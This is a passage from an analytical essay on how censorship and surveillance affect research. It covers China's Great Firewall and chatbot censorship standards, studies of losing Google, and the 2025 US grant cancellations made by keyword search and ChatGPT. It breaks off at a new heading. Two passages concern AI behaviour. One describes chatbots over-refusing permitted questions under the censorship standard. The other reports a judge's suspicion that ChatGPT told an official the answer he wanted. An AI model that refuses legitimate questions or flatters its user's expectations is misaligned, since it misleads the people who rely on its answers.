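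Scientists could react more or less strongly than the public. They have a professional reason to read about pathogens or explosives, so they can easily give an innocent explanation. But they may also have more to lose, especially if they depend on a visa, a security clearance or a government grant. The Russian student at the photocopier in Los Angeles, whose identity the FBI knew, was in a weaker position than an anonymous visitor to Wikipedia.

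Publishers could help test this without identifying anyone by releasing monthly download counts, separated by country, for papers on dangerous pathogens and for other biology papers. Comparing the two would show whether reading changed after a well-publicised investigation. Several years of earlier figures would also let researchers account for the June dip that complicates Penney's results.

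## Internet filtering and invention in China

The Chinese government blocks all of Wikipedia, along with Google and many foreign news sites. By contrast, someone who avoided Wikipedia's article on dirty bombs in 2013 for fear of the NSA could still have opened it. The loss of Google in China let economists measure what happens to research when information becomes hard to find. Three studies found clear losses. But Chinese science and industry grew very fast in the same years, so it is hard to judge how much the losses mattered.

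### The firewall and the platforms

The equipment that inspects internet traffic crossing the Chinese border is usually called the Great Firewall. It drops connections to foreign addresses on a blocklist, or answers a request for a banned site with a false address so that the page never loads. It also searches unencrypted traffic for forbidden words and breaks the connection when it finds one. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, which hides the words of a search but usually leaves the name of the site visible. The censors then have to block the whole site or allow all of it, so they block search engines that refuse to censor themselves, and physicists lose access along with dissidents.

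Filters that match strings of letters can also block harmless searches by mistake. On March 30, 2010, ordinary Google searches failed in much of China for most of the day, although some advanced searches still worked. According to ITPro's *Google changes tune, accuses China of blocking search*, Google first blamed its own addition of the characters "gs_rfai" to the web address of each search. It thought the letters "rfa" had set off a filter aimed at Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster banned in China. Hours later Google realised that it had added the characters a week earlier, and concluded that something in the firewall must have changed that day. The letters may still have triggered the block, but outsiders could not tell whether it was a filtering mistake or a decision to block Google.

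In China, companies do most of the censoring, because the law holds any firm that runs an online platform responsible for what its users post. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Australian think tank, compares these firms to deputy sheriffs. Platforms check posts against lists of banned words, including words inside pictures and in transcripts of speech. They can delete a post, restrict the account, or rank the post so low that hardly anyone sees it. Users seldom learn how the platform reached its decision and have no formal way to appeal. Companies have good reason to delete too much, since a missed post can bring trouble with the government and a wrongly deleted one rarely harms them.

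A virtual private network (VPN) can get round the border filter by sending traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad. In a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University, one of the best in China, 26% said they regularly used a VPN, but none of the common methods worked well. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, cite this survey and note that the penalties start at a fine of 100 yuan (about $14). They also mention a five-year prison sentence, which went to a man who ran a VPN service.

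The government permits some VPNs. These also block many foreign sites, and officials monitor them closely, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the campaign group Human Rights in China. A scientist who uses one to read foreign literature therefore has to accept being watched. The bulletin also describes leaked traffic records from Xinjiang, where on average only 4% of internet traffic went outside China. Xinjiang is the most heavily policed region in the country, so the figure is a poor guide to internet use in a Shanghai laboratory.

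### Language models as censors

Lists of banned words miss anything phrased indirectly. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive content. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty, a news report on a corrupt Communist Party member, and a plea for help from someone whose local police were extorting entrepreneurs. The model can flag such a plea even if it contains no banned word.

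Human censors still work alongside software. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found companies hiring people to judge satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive. Most of the jobs paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. These workers also report the software's false positives and misses so that engineers can improve it. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper for small websites to inspect everything their users write.

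Companies have to make their chatbots censor answers. They must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before they launch it, and they had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. They also have to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. A national standard issued in 2025 tells developers to leave out any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". A large foreign archive could fail this test because of its political pages, and developers would then have to leave out its science pages too.

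The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones. Suppose one question in 1,000 from the public concerns a forbidden subject. Out of 100,000 questions, a model that only just met both targets would refuse 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and almost 5,000 of the 99,900 permitted ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be false positives. The real share is probably lower, because the permitted test questions include history and culture, where mistaken refusals are likely, while many users want help with code or homework.

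The list of forbidden subjects includes scholarly topics. A set of test questions that accompanies the standard includes "How can curricula encourage students to question dominant ideology?" as a violation of socialist values, though it is an ordinary question in education research. Ryan and colleagues also showed Chinese and American models 200 images, including photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The Chinese models often refused to describe sensitive pictures, left out the sensitive part or repeated the official account. Some refused even when they ran on American servers, so the restriction was probably in the models themselves. OpenAI's model also held back on some images, and Google's was the most open. An incomplete answer may harm a historian more than a refusal, because she may not notice that anything is missing.

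Other tools assess people rather than texts. In May 2026 HRIC reported that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, was developing AI to estimate a person's "political risk". The software would use internet activity, location data and telecommunications records, and could score people who had not yet done anything in public.

Evidence about universities is weaker. *The Algorithmic Commissar* (Rodas, 2026) describes campuses where students have to use approved apps for attendance, messages and network access, and where software searches the data for likely dissenters. A student with a bad mark in her personal file can then lose out on a scholarship or a public-sector job. But the essay relies on other people's reports, and its main source on the climate of fear is a Human Rights Watch report about academic freedom in Hong Kong. Much of that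 fear was that classmates would inform on each other, which doesn't require AI. Rodas gives no example of software flagging a particular academic's research.

### Losing Google

Google opened a censored Chinese search page in 2006. By the end of 2009 it had about 40% of the market, and Baidu, its Chinese rival, had most of the rest. In January 2010, after hackers in China attacked the company and broke into the accounts of human rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring its results. In March it began sending Chinese users to its Hong Kong site, which the government soon blocked. Google ended the redirection on June 30. On June 1, 2014, the government blocked all of Google's services without warning.

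Scientific databases stayed open, and researchers who knew which paper they wanted could still go to the journal's website, but they had lost a good way of finding papers they did not know about. Just before Google left, *Nature* surveyed almost 800 Chinese researchers, and more than 80% said they used Google to find academic papers. Baidu ranked Chinese pages above foreign ones. The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* compares searches for a US patent by its number. Google found the patent, while Baidu returned a parcel tracking number on one attempt and a currency conversion on another.

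What economists call "distant search" was harmed most. A battery chemist who looks up another battery additive is searching locally, among things she partly knows. If she finds a useful membrane in a paper on kidney dialysis, she has searched distantly. Local search is quick and tends to produce small improvements. Distant search fails more often but is more likely to lead to something new. It also depends more on a search engine, because she wouldn't think to browse a kidney journal.

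Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, tested this with the 2014 block. Using difference-in-differences on US patents, they compared inventors in China with inventors who had similar patents in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after the block. The inventors in China began to draw on knowledge closer to what they already knew, especially in fields close to science, where a useful idea is more likely to come from a paper the inventor has never heard of. The economic value of their inventions also fell by about 8%, or $57,000, relative to those of the comparison group.

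The design has two limits. Inventors in China apply for American patents only on inventions that seem worth protecting in the United States, so the results may not hold for the far larger number of inventions patented only in China. Anything else that changed in 2014 for inventors in China, but not for those in neighbouring countries, would also look like an effect of losing Google.

In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues avoided the second problem by comparing companies within China that had cited foreign patents before Google left in 2010 with those that had not. The companies that relied on foreign knowledge then produced fewer and weaker patents, and the effect lasted. It was larger in industries dominated by foreign technology, in regions with their own web filters, and for companies with few other ways to learn about foreign work. They also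 cited fewer foreign patents, as one would expect if they could no longer find them.

One of their robustness checks gives an idea of the size. When Kong and colleagues dated the loss to 2012 instead of 2010, the logarithm of one plus a company's yearly patents fell by 0.34 relative to the comparison group. A company that would otherwise have filed ten patents in a year would then have filed

(1 + 10) × *e*^(−0.34) − 1 ≈ 6.8.

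This calculation accounts for changes over time in each industry and province. But companies that cite foreign patents may also sell more abroad, and exporters could have done worse after the financial crisis than other companies in the same industry.

The appendix has a separate estimate for inventors who work without a company or institution. Those who had cited foreign patents became 4.3 percentage points less likely to file a successful patent application in a given year, relative to those who had not. This result is less convincing because anyone who had cited a foreign patent before Google left must have applied for a patent by then, while some of the others may have filed their first one later. That difference alone would produce a relative drop, unless everyone in the comparison group had also patented before.

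### Economists after 2010

Hussinger and Palladini studied academic economists in a discussion paper for ZEW, a German research institute. They chose economics because it needs little equipment and its results appear mostly in journals. They followed 1,141 economists at universities in China and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan from 2007 to 2017, and counted their papers in English-language journals. They split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors counted as a quarter for each. The table shows the estimated changes after Google left, relative to Hong Kong and Taiwan.

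| Economists in China | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| All | −28% | −30% |
| With foreign co-authors | −20% | −22% |
| Most-cited quarter | −39.5% | −37.5% |
| Least-cited quarter | −20% | no significant change |

For the average economist, a 28% drop meant 0.08 fewer papers a year, or about one paper every twelve years. The most-cited economists lost more, perhaps because researchers closest to the frontier need new results soonest. References to work less than three years old also declined more in China than in the comparison group, which supports this explanation.

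Collaborators seem to have replaced part of what Google did. A co-author in London can mention a new paper or suggest a method before her colleague in Wuhan knows what to look for. About two thirds of the economists in China had foreign co-authors. If that group lost 20% and all the economists together lost 28%, those without foreign co-authors must have lost more than 40%. Zheng and Wang likewise found that inventors with larger networks suffered less. People with many contacts may differ in other ways, such as reading English more easily, so their contacts may not explain the whole difference.

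The drop appeared suspiciously fast, in 2011, although a paper in economics can take a year or more to get through peer review. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that losing Google delayed the last revisions of papers that journals had nearly accepted. They also found no effect among economists who had published in the leading journals, which they attribute to those journals' longer reviews. But longer reviews should only have delayed the drop, and their data run for seven years after Google left. There were very few economists in this group, so the missing effect could also be due to chance. Some economists may have moved to Chinese-language journals, which the study did not count.

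The three studies also disagree on some points. Hussinger and Palladini treat Google as practically unusable from the middle of 2010, while Zheng and Wang found an effect of losing it in 2014, which is possible only if many inventors were still using it. Kong and colleagues found a lasting effect that was stronger where local filters were in place, but among the economists studied, the effect faded with time and was no stronger in provinces with local filters. All three studies found a loss among people who needed foreign knowledge, and I trust that finding more than any of the percentages.

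Unlike the estimates for East Germany, these results concern blocked information. Fear may still play a part, because people who are afraid of a fine will not use a VPN to get around the block. None of the studies separates the effect of fear from the effect of blocking.

### Growth behind the firewall

China's record since 2010 seems to contradict all this. Its patent office received about a fifth of the world's patent applications in 2010 and now receives nearly half. Chinese scientists now publish more highly cited papers than Americans do. Chinese companies release the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing how they are used. These models are only months behind the leading American systems.

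A defender of the firewall could go further and argue that it helped Chinese invention. Without competition from Google and Facebook, Baidu and Tencent had a huge home market largely to themselves and could spend the profits on AI research. The censors had little reason to interfere with chemistry or engineering, and scientists could still reach the main databases. The three Google studies cannot rule out such a benefit. Kong and colleagues compared Chinese companies with each other, so anything that helped all of them equally would not show up in their estimate. The other two studies would detect a benefit only if it reached the inventors or economists in their samples within a few years.

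Patent counts exaggerate China's progress because local governments long subsidised applications. A better measure is whether a patent differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones. VoxChina's *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* explains how to calculate this from the text of patents. With this method, the economist Philipp Boeing and his co-authors found that the average importance of Chinese patents fell from 2000 to 2010 and has risen since. The VoxChina summary of their work reports a decline instead, so the recent rise is uncertain. The researchers also found that Chinese patents now depend much less on foreign knowledge. This could mean that Chinese inventors no longer need it, or that they have trouble finding it.

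Surveillance itself has created work for inventors. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied Chinese facial recognition companies. They found that local police bought more facial recognition software after protests and other unrest. Within two years of winning its first police contract in an area with above-average recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting, and other AI companies did not seem to lose business.

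Beraja and colleagues tested whether a booming local economy might have caused both the unrest and the new software. They used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with programming, and got similar results. They also compared police contracts with contracts from other government offices in the same areas. The police contracts led to 9.8 more products, but the difference shrank to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.8, after they adjusted for the size of the company and the contract. When they predicted unrest from the weather, the adjusted difference was 4.1 and statistically significant. Money therefore probably explains part of the effect. Another likely cause is government data, such as video of faces, which a company can also use to develop commercial products.

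This is good evidence that a government can stimulate a technology by buying it for political control. It does not show that surveillance is good for research in general, because the study measured the companies that sell the software, not the people under surveillance. The software also helped suppress unrest. In areas where the police had bought more of it, weather that usually draws people out to protest had less effect. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small advances and do not claim that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI.

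A filter can also reduce the output of a field that is still growing. Suppose that without the filter a field would have gone from 100 papers a year to 300, and that the filter reduced this by 28%. The field would still publish 216 papers, more than twice as many as before, and the total alone would not reveal the loss. The Google studies are useful because they compare China with something other than its own past. But the 28% applies only to economists who published both before and after 2010. Hussinger and Palladini had to exclude 39,508 authors who did not, and newcomers probably account for much of China's growth.

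Chinese spending on research and the number of trained scientists rose so quickly that they could easily have outweighed losses of this size. Chinese scientists have produced many world-leading results since an unnamed Chinese academic said, in an article republished by China Digital Times, that such results were very difficult to achieve without knowing what other countries had done. Either the filter kept less from them than he feared or they found ways around it. Language models may have reduced the filter's effect further, because a chatbot trained on foreign papers can suggest a distant idea to someone who cannot use Google, though it will be less help to a historian of 1989.

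### Research on the origins of COVID-19

The government has the most reason to restrict research that could embarrass it, and national totals are a poor measure of such research. In April 2020 two Chinese universities posted, and soon took down, notices about new rules for papers on COVID-19. Most papers needed only the approval of the university's academic committee. A paper on the origin of the virus also had to go to the education ministry and then to a task force under the State Council, China's cabinet, before the authors could submit it to a journal.

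These rules were a prior restraint and did not involve internet filters. An official check on hurried papers is defensible early in a pandemic, when a mistake can cause panic or lead doctors to use the wrong treatment. But the rules were stricter for papers on the pandemic's origin than for papers on treatment, where errors could have harmed patients directly. This suggests that the government was more worried about blame than about errors.

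Scientists could also be punished. In January 2020 a team in Shanghai published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus, which laboratories around the world used to develop tests and vaccines. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". The closure showed other scientists that publishing without permission was risky, whether or not a written rule forbade it.

The effects have lasted. In June 2025 an expert group of the World Health Organization said that China had still not provided genetic sequences from many early patients, detailed information about animals sold at markets in Wuhan, or information about the work and safety of the city's laboratories. Without these, the group could not determine how the pandemic began. Chinese scientists have published tens of thousands of other papers on COVID-19, so a few dozen missing studies of its origin would not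 noticeably change the total.

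## Keyword and chatbot screening of US research grants

The US government pays for much of the country's academic research, and in 2025 it began cancelling grants on subjects that the new administration disliked. Officials picked out these grants with keyword searches and, at one agency, with ChatGPT. Scholars remained free to read and publish what they liked, and the government has no general power to make them seek approval before they publish, as China did for papers on the origin of COVID-19. But economists at universities that depend heavily on one of the agencies that cancelled grants soon wrote less about gender, race and the environment, including in papers the agency had not paid for.

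### How officials chose the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and historical research. Panels of scholars, then staff, then an advisory council normally review each application before the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall the agency ending only a couple of grants after awarding them, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms.

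In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, within three days. The public knows how this happened because scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which mentioned neither keyword searches nor AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more, and the officials involved had to testify. Federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process from this evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

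In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff rated the connection of each grant awarded since President Biden took office in 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, took over the work. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before.

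Before the two men met the agency's leaders on March 12, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words on what he called a Detection List, including "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". His "Craziest Grants" included a virtual reality tour of Mesa Verde National Park and Wupatki National Monument, guided by descendants of the Native Americans who had lived there.

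Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave it 1,162 grant descriptions, according to the index of court exhibits in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*. The prompt for each began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for an answer of under 120 characters, including a yes or no and an explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, and he gave ChatGPT only the short descriptions. At a minute each, one person could have read all the descriptions in about 19 hours, so using ChatGPT saved at most two or three days' work.

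Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On April 1 he told Fox that grants should continue wherever the rationale clearly showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent most of the notices on April 2, from an address outside the agency and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

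In the notices, the agency said it was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda", without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. A historian who received one, and colleagues who heard about it, could only guess which subject or word had led to the loss of her grant. If Schauer's account of deterrence is right, such vagueness should make people avoid more subjects than the government objects to.

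Some scholars had planned a year's leave around the funding. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches at Pennsylvania State University, was about to start a book on a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. She says the agency had required her to take a year's leave as a condition of her $60,000 grant. The philosopher Katalin Balog was three months into a year away from teaching, working on a book about consciousness, when she lost the rest of her fellowship.

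### What ChatGPT flagged

Some of the projects that ChatGPT marked as DEI dealt with race or sex, such as a study of deaths at government boarding schools for Native American children. Others had no sensible connection with DEI. ChatGPT flagged an edition of all the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It flagged the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, for celebrating Dutch colonial culture, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert tapes for sharing cultural heritage. For a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, ChatGPT only summarised the project and added "#DEI".

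It also flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, including surveillance and detention in Xinjiang. McMahon pointed out that both US parties had long condemned this persecution and that the first Trump administration had also condemned it.

ChatGPT answered yes for a grant to hold discussions with military veterans about Chinese American veterans from the Second World War to Afghanistan. It answered no for a grant that brought together veterans and serving soldiers in West Texas to discuss books about war, because the project "focuses on veterans". The main difference that affected the answers was that the first description named an ethnic group.

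The wording of the prompt probably explains many of these mistakes. Almost any work on history or culture relates to diversity "at all" if the term is left undefined. The applicants' language also contributed. A whaling museum on Long Island had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT gave that as its reason. A simple search for the word would have made the same mistake. Applicants had good reason to use such language, because the law that created the agency requires it to pay particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

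McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred which answer Fox wanted and given it. That is possible, but ChatGPT did sometimes answer no, and the court had no experimental evidence. Someone could test this by giving the same model the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question. The court did not need to count the errors, so the rate of false positives is unknown.

A more accurate classifier would have saved few of these grants, though. About 1,477 were on the lists to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. The share marked for cancellation was therefore

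1,477 ÷ (1,477 + 40) ≈ 97%.

Officials had labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. Several hundred others had no such label, and McMahon concluded that they were cancelled because the Biden administration had awarded them. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. A "yes" therefore ruled a grant out, and few grants that received a "no" were kept. Those kept were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

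### Keyword searches at the science agencies

Larger funders used keywords to choose which grants to cut. Several agencies explained the process in court documents filed in 2026, in a lawsuit brought by University of California researchers over the loss of roughly $2 billion in federal grants. The agencies admitted ending grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to the education news site Higher Ed Dive. Such a direct admission is unusual because the government normally denies punishing opinions.

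The National Science Foundation (NSF) took its keywords from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, which accused the foundation of politicising science. The report listed hundreds of terms, including "historically", "biases", "clean energy" and "hate speech". The foundation used an internal search tool to find matching grants and cancelled them by form letter "using general criteria", without assessing each one. It gave the court a list of the grants it had cut this way but did not say which term led to each cancellation.

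A keyword search matches a word regardless of its meaning. The Cruz list included "institutional" and "traumatic", according to Higher Ed Dive's comparison of four agencies' lists, so proposals on institutional investors or traumatic brain injury would match. The Defense Department's list included "solar", "wind" and "air quality management" as well as "pay equity". None of the four agencies told the court that anyone had read the matching proposals individually before cancelling them.

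The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, connected some cancellations to particular terms. It ended a grant of nearly $200,000 for research on Alzheimer's disease and dementia among Black women because of the phrase "structural racism". A project on diabetes in pregnancy among Asian Americans lost its funding over the term "health equality". The University of California, Irvine, lost about $256,000 in grant money for recruiting and keeping minority students in science because of the phrase "workforce diversity". Court orders later restored the Alzheimer's and Irvine grants.

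Some of these scientists could have protected themselves by choosing other words, since a medical researcher can study dementia among Black women without mentioning "structural racism". Different wording would not have helped everyone, because the NIH also cancelled dozens of grants that came with extra money meant to support researchers from underrepresented groups, and it told the court that it had specifically targeted grants at the University of California's ten campuses.

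### The right to set priorities

The government's main defence is that a funder may decide what to pay for. Nobody has a right to a grant, and voters can choose an administration that wants to spend the money differently. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government withhold federal family-planning money from programs that offered abortion as a method. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983) it held that Congress need not subsidise lobbying. The argument is serious because every funder has to prefer some subjects to others, and a rule against changing those preferences would let one administration bind the next.

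McMahon answered that in both cases Congress had set the limit. Congress had never told the humanities endowment to avoid work on race, sex or minorities. The endowment's 1965 founding law, as amended, expressly supports work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. The law gives authority over grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. The scholars were also speaking for themselves, and the agency's terms provide a disclaimer that a funded book does not necessarily represent its views. She wrote that the government can choose its own message but cannot withdraw money from private speakers because it dislikes their opinions.

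On May 7, 2026, she ruled that the cancellations had violated the First Amendment and that DOGE had no power to make them. She also found unconstitutional discrimination, because officials had used race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel. Fox had testified that a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

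The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any judgment about viewpoints. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers, and the government could not name a case in which he had disagreed with an answer and kept the grant. If other courts agree, agencies will be responsible for a program's classifications whenever they act on them, even if nobody there can explain them.

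The weakest step in the ruling may be its treatment of DEI as a viewpoint. A history of a massacre is a subject, and courts give funders more freedom to choose subjects than to penalise opinions. McMahon replied that the deciding factor was the officials' own perception, and that they had cancelled grants because they saw a disfavoured view in them. A higher court might disagree, but her finding that DOGE lacked authority would still stand because it does not depend on what DEI means.

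The ruling also accepts that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, so it protects scholars who are still writing applications less. Some other cases go further. Higher Ed Dive reported that the NIH agreed, in a settlement with 16 state attorneys general, to restart its review of applications without its guidance against DEI. In July 2026 another federal judge ruled that the administration could not cancel existing grants merely because they did not fit its new priorities. The NSF had weakened that kind of defence in the California case by telling the court that it had not moved the money to other projects.

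McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but she did not order it to pay the grant holders immediately. In 2025 the Supreme Court had decided in the NIH dispute that researchers seeking cancelled grant money must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears financial claims against the government. McMahon kept the humanities case because it rested on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority rather than on the grant agreements. Jurisdiction would probably be the government's best point on appeal. The day after her ruling, Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The scholarly associations had already appealed in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed their separate challenge to the closure of programs and the loss of staff.

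### Economists' working papers after February 2025

Nervous researchers may leave sentences out of their papers, and these omissions are harder to find than cancelled grants, which appear in court records. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat*, looked for such omissions in economics. Economists usually circulate working papers before journals review them, so a change in what they write can show up within months, and editors or referees cannot have caused it.

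The three economists collected 14,412 working papers that an American and a European research network published between January 2020 and December 2025. They started with 174 terms that The New York Times had reported as flagged by federal agencies in early 2025, and added variants to make 197. Many of these terms have other meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares in a company and "bias" a statistical error. The economists therefore used a language model to classify each listed term found in an abstract as concerning gender, race, the environment, economic inequality or something else. In 1,991 papers, or 13.8%, at least one term concerned gender, race or the environment.

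This resembles what Fox did, since the prompt was short and even told the model that the Trump administration had censored the word. But no one lost a grant over the model's mistakes, and those mistakes could create a false effect only if they became more common for one group of universities than for another after the list appeared.

Rohner and colleagues classed American universities as more dependent on the NSF if it funded an above-median share of their research spending. In 1,623 papers, most of the American authors worked at such universities. The main comparison group was 8,407 other papers by Americans. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare how the share of papers whose abstracts use a listed word about gender, race or the environment changed in the two groups.

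That share fell by 7.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others (*p* = 0.003). Their average over the whole period was about 15%, so the drop is roughly half. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2025. A comparison with British universities shows a drop of 7.4 points.

The 7.5-point drop amounts to only about 20 papers, since the more dependent universities produced about 270 a year. The *p*-value is also probably too low, because the calculation treats papers from the same university as independent, although their authors face the same pressure. When Rohner and colleagues compared each economist with his or her own earlier papers and allowed for this shared pressure, the drop shrank to 4.6 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). Part of the 7.5-point drop may therefore come from a change in who published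 in 2025. The same check with British universities as the comparison group gives a drop of only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The estimates could also be too low. The less dependent universities also receive NSF money, and many rely on the NIH. If their economists became more careful too, the comparison leaves out that part of the effect.

### Papers without NSF money

The foundation applied the word lists to grants and applications and had no control over working papers. A change only in papers it had funded would be simple to explain, because cancelled projects produce no papers and grant holders might reword an abstract to protect money they already had. A change in other papers is better evidence of self-censorship, because their authors had no current grant from the foundation at stake in that work. They may have worried about their next application or their university's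 standing.

Rohner and colleagues repeated the analysis without papers that acknowledged money from the NSF or its division for social and economic sciences. The drop was 7.3 points, against 7.1 in the same sample with those papers included. Only 491 of the 7,503 papers in this sample, or 6.5%, acknowledged such money. Cancelled grants alone could hardly have caused a drop this large.

Self-censorship is the most likely explanation for the change in papers without NSF money, since the foundation had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026 and economists had good reason to expect more. The three economists' conclusion that only self-censorship can explain the change is a little too strong. A university may have advised its staff to be careful, or a department may have lost assistants who worked on several people's projects. Also, when the three compared each author's earlier and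 later papers and left out the funded ones, the drop was 3.8 points and no longer significant.

Tenure does not seem to have made much difference. Economists who had earned their doctorates more than 12 years earlier reacted about as strongly as more recent graduates, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate gap. Senior professors are harder to fire, but they often run research groups that depend on grants.

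### Words or topics

Rohner and colleagues describe their result as a change in research topics, but their more detailed estimates support a narrower reading, that economists changed what they put in their abstracts. The table compares the more dependent universities with other American ones. The percentages are converted from estimates that the paper reports as logarithms.

| Measure | Across papers | Same authors over time |
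|---|---|---|
| Abstract uses a listed word about gender, race or environment | −7.5 points (*p* = 0.003) | −4.6 points (*p* = 0.059) |
| Abstract uses any listed word | −3.7 points (*p* = 0.318) | −6.2 points (*p* = 0.072) |
| Number of such words about gender, race or environment in the abstract | −43% (*p* = 0.014) | −38% (*p* = 0.001) |
| Number of such words about gender, race or environment in the full text | −25% (*p* = 0.185) | −19% (*p* = 0.085) |
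| Number of all listed words in the full text | −13% (*p* = 0.175) | −9% (*p* = 0.191) |

The estimated drop in listed words is about half as large in the full texts as in the abstracts, and chance could explain the drop in the full texts. If economists had abandoned whole topics, the two drops should have been about equal. But a full text contains about 80 listed words on average, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this doesn't rule out a change of topic.

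The timing also suggests that authors edited their abstracts. The drop reached 10.8 points in the first half of 2025, but an empirical economics paper usually takes more than a few months, so most of these authors must have chosen their topics before the list existed. They could still delete a sentence saying that a policy had helped women more than men. The papers did not become noticeably shorter, which suggests that authors did not cut whole sections on such differences. Some economists may also have held back finished papers on sensitive subjects, although the number of papers per author did not fall significantly.

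Economists also did not avoid every word on the list. "Inequality" is on it, yet abstracts about economic inequality were no rarer than before. Economists seem to have considered which subjects would annoy the administration, not which words a search would find. That fits Penney's theory that people who feel threatened keep talking but say what seems acceptable. Avoiding only those subjects would be poor protection against the NSF's search tool, which could not tell one use of a word from another.

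The standard subject codes that economists attach to their papers could help show whether they have abandoned a topic or only reworded their abstracts. An author who removes "gender" from an abstract may still file the paper under the code for the economics of gender. If the word became rarer in abstracts but the code was used as often as before, the research probably continued.

Grants show a much steeper drop in one phrase. Grist, an American environmental news site, counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned climate change in 2023 and 148 in 2025. The reported decline of 77% does not match these numbers, because

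1 − 148 ÷ 889 ≈ 83%.

A 77% fall from 889 grants would have left about 204. A fall of that size to 148 would have started from about 640, so the percentage may refer to a different starting year or be a mistake.

Even the correct percentage does not show how much climate research disappeared. The NSF may have rejected more climate proposals or made fewer grants of any kind. Applicants may also have written "extreme weather" where they would once have written "climate change". Grist's count includes only successful applications, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The NSF could, because it also holds the proposals it rejected.

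Rewording also makes keyword searches less useful to the government. A search for "climate change" misses a proposal that says "extreme weather" instead, but a language model can recognise the subject without the phrase. An agency determined to find such proposals would have reason to replace its keyword list with a chatbot. Applicants would then have to change the research itself to avoid being flagged.

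## Visa checks on foreign researchers in the United States

In 2025 the US government began using visas and deportation against foreigners who had spoken up for Palestinians, and later against some who work on false information and abuse online. Researchers' associations sued over both policies. The lawsuits brought out internal memos and sworn accounts of people giving up research, but no count of how many did.

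### What officials read

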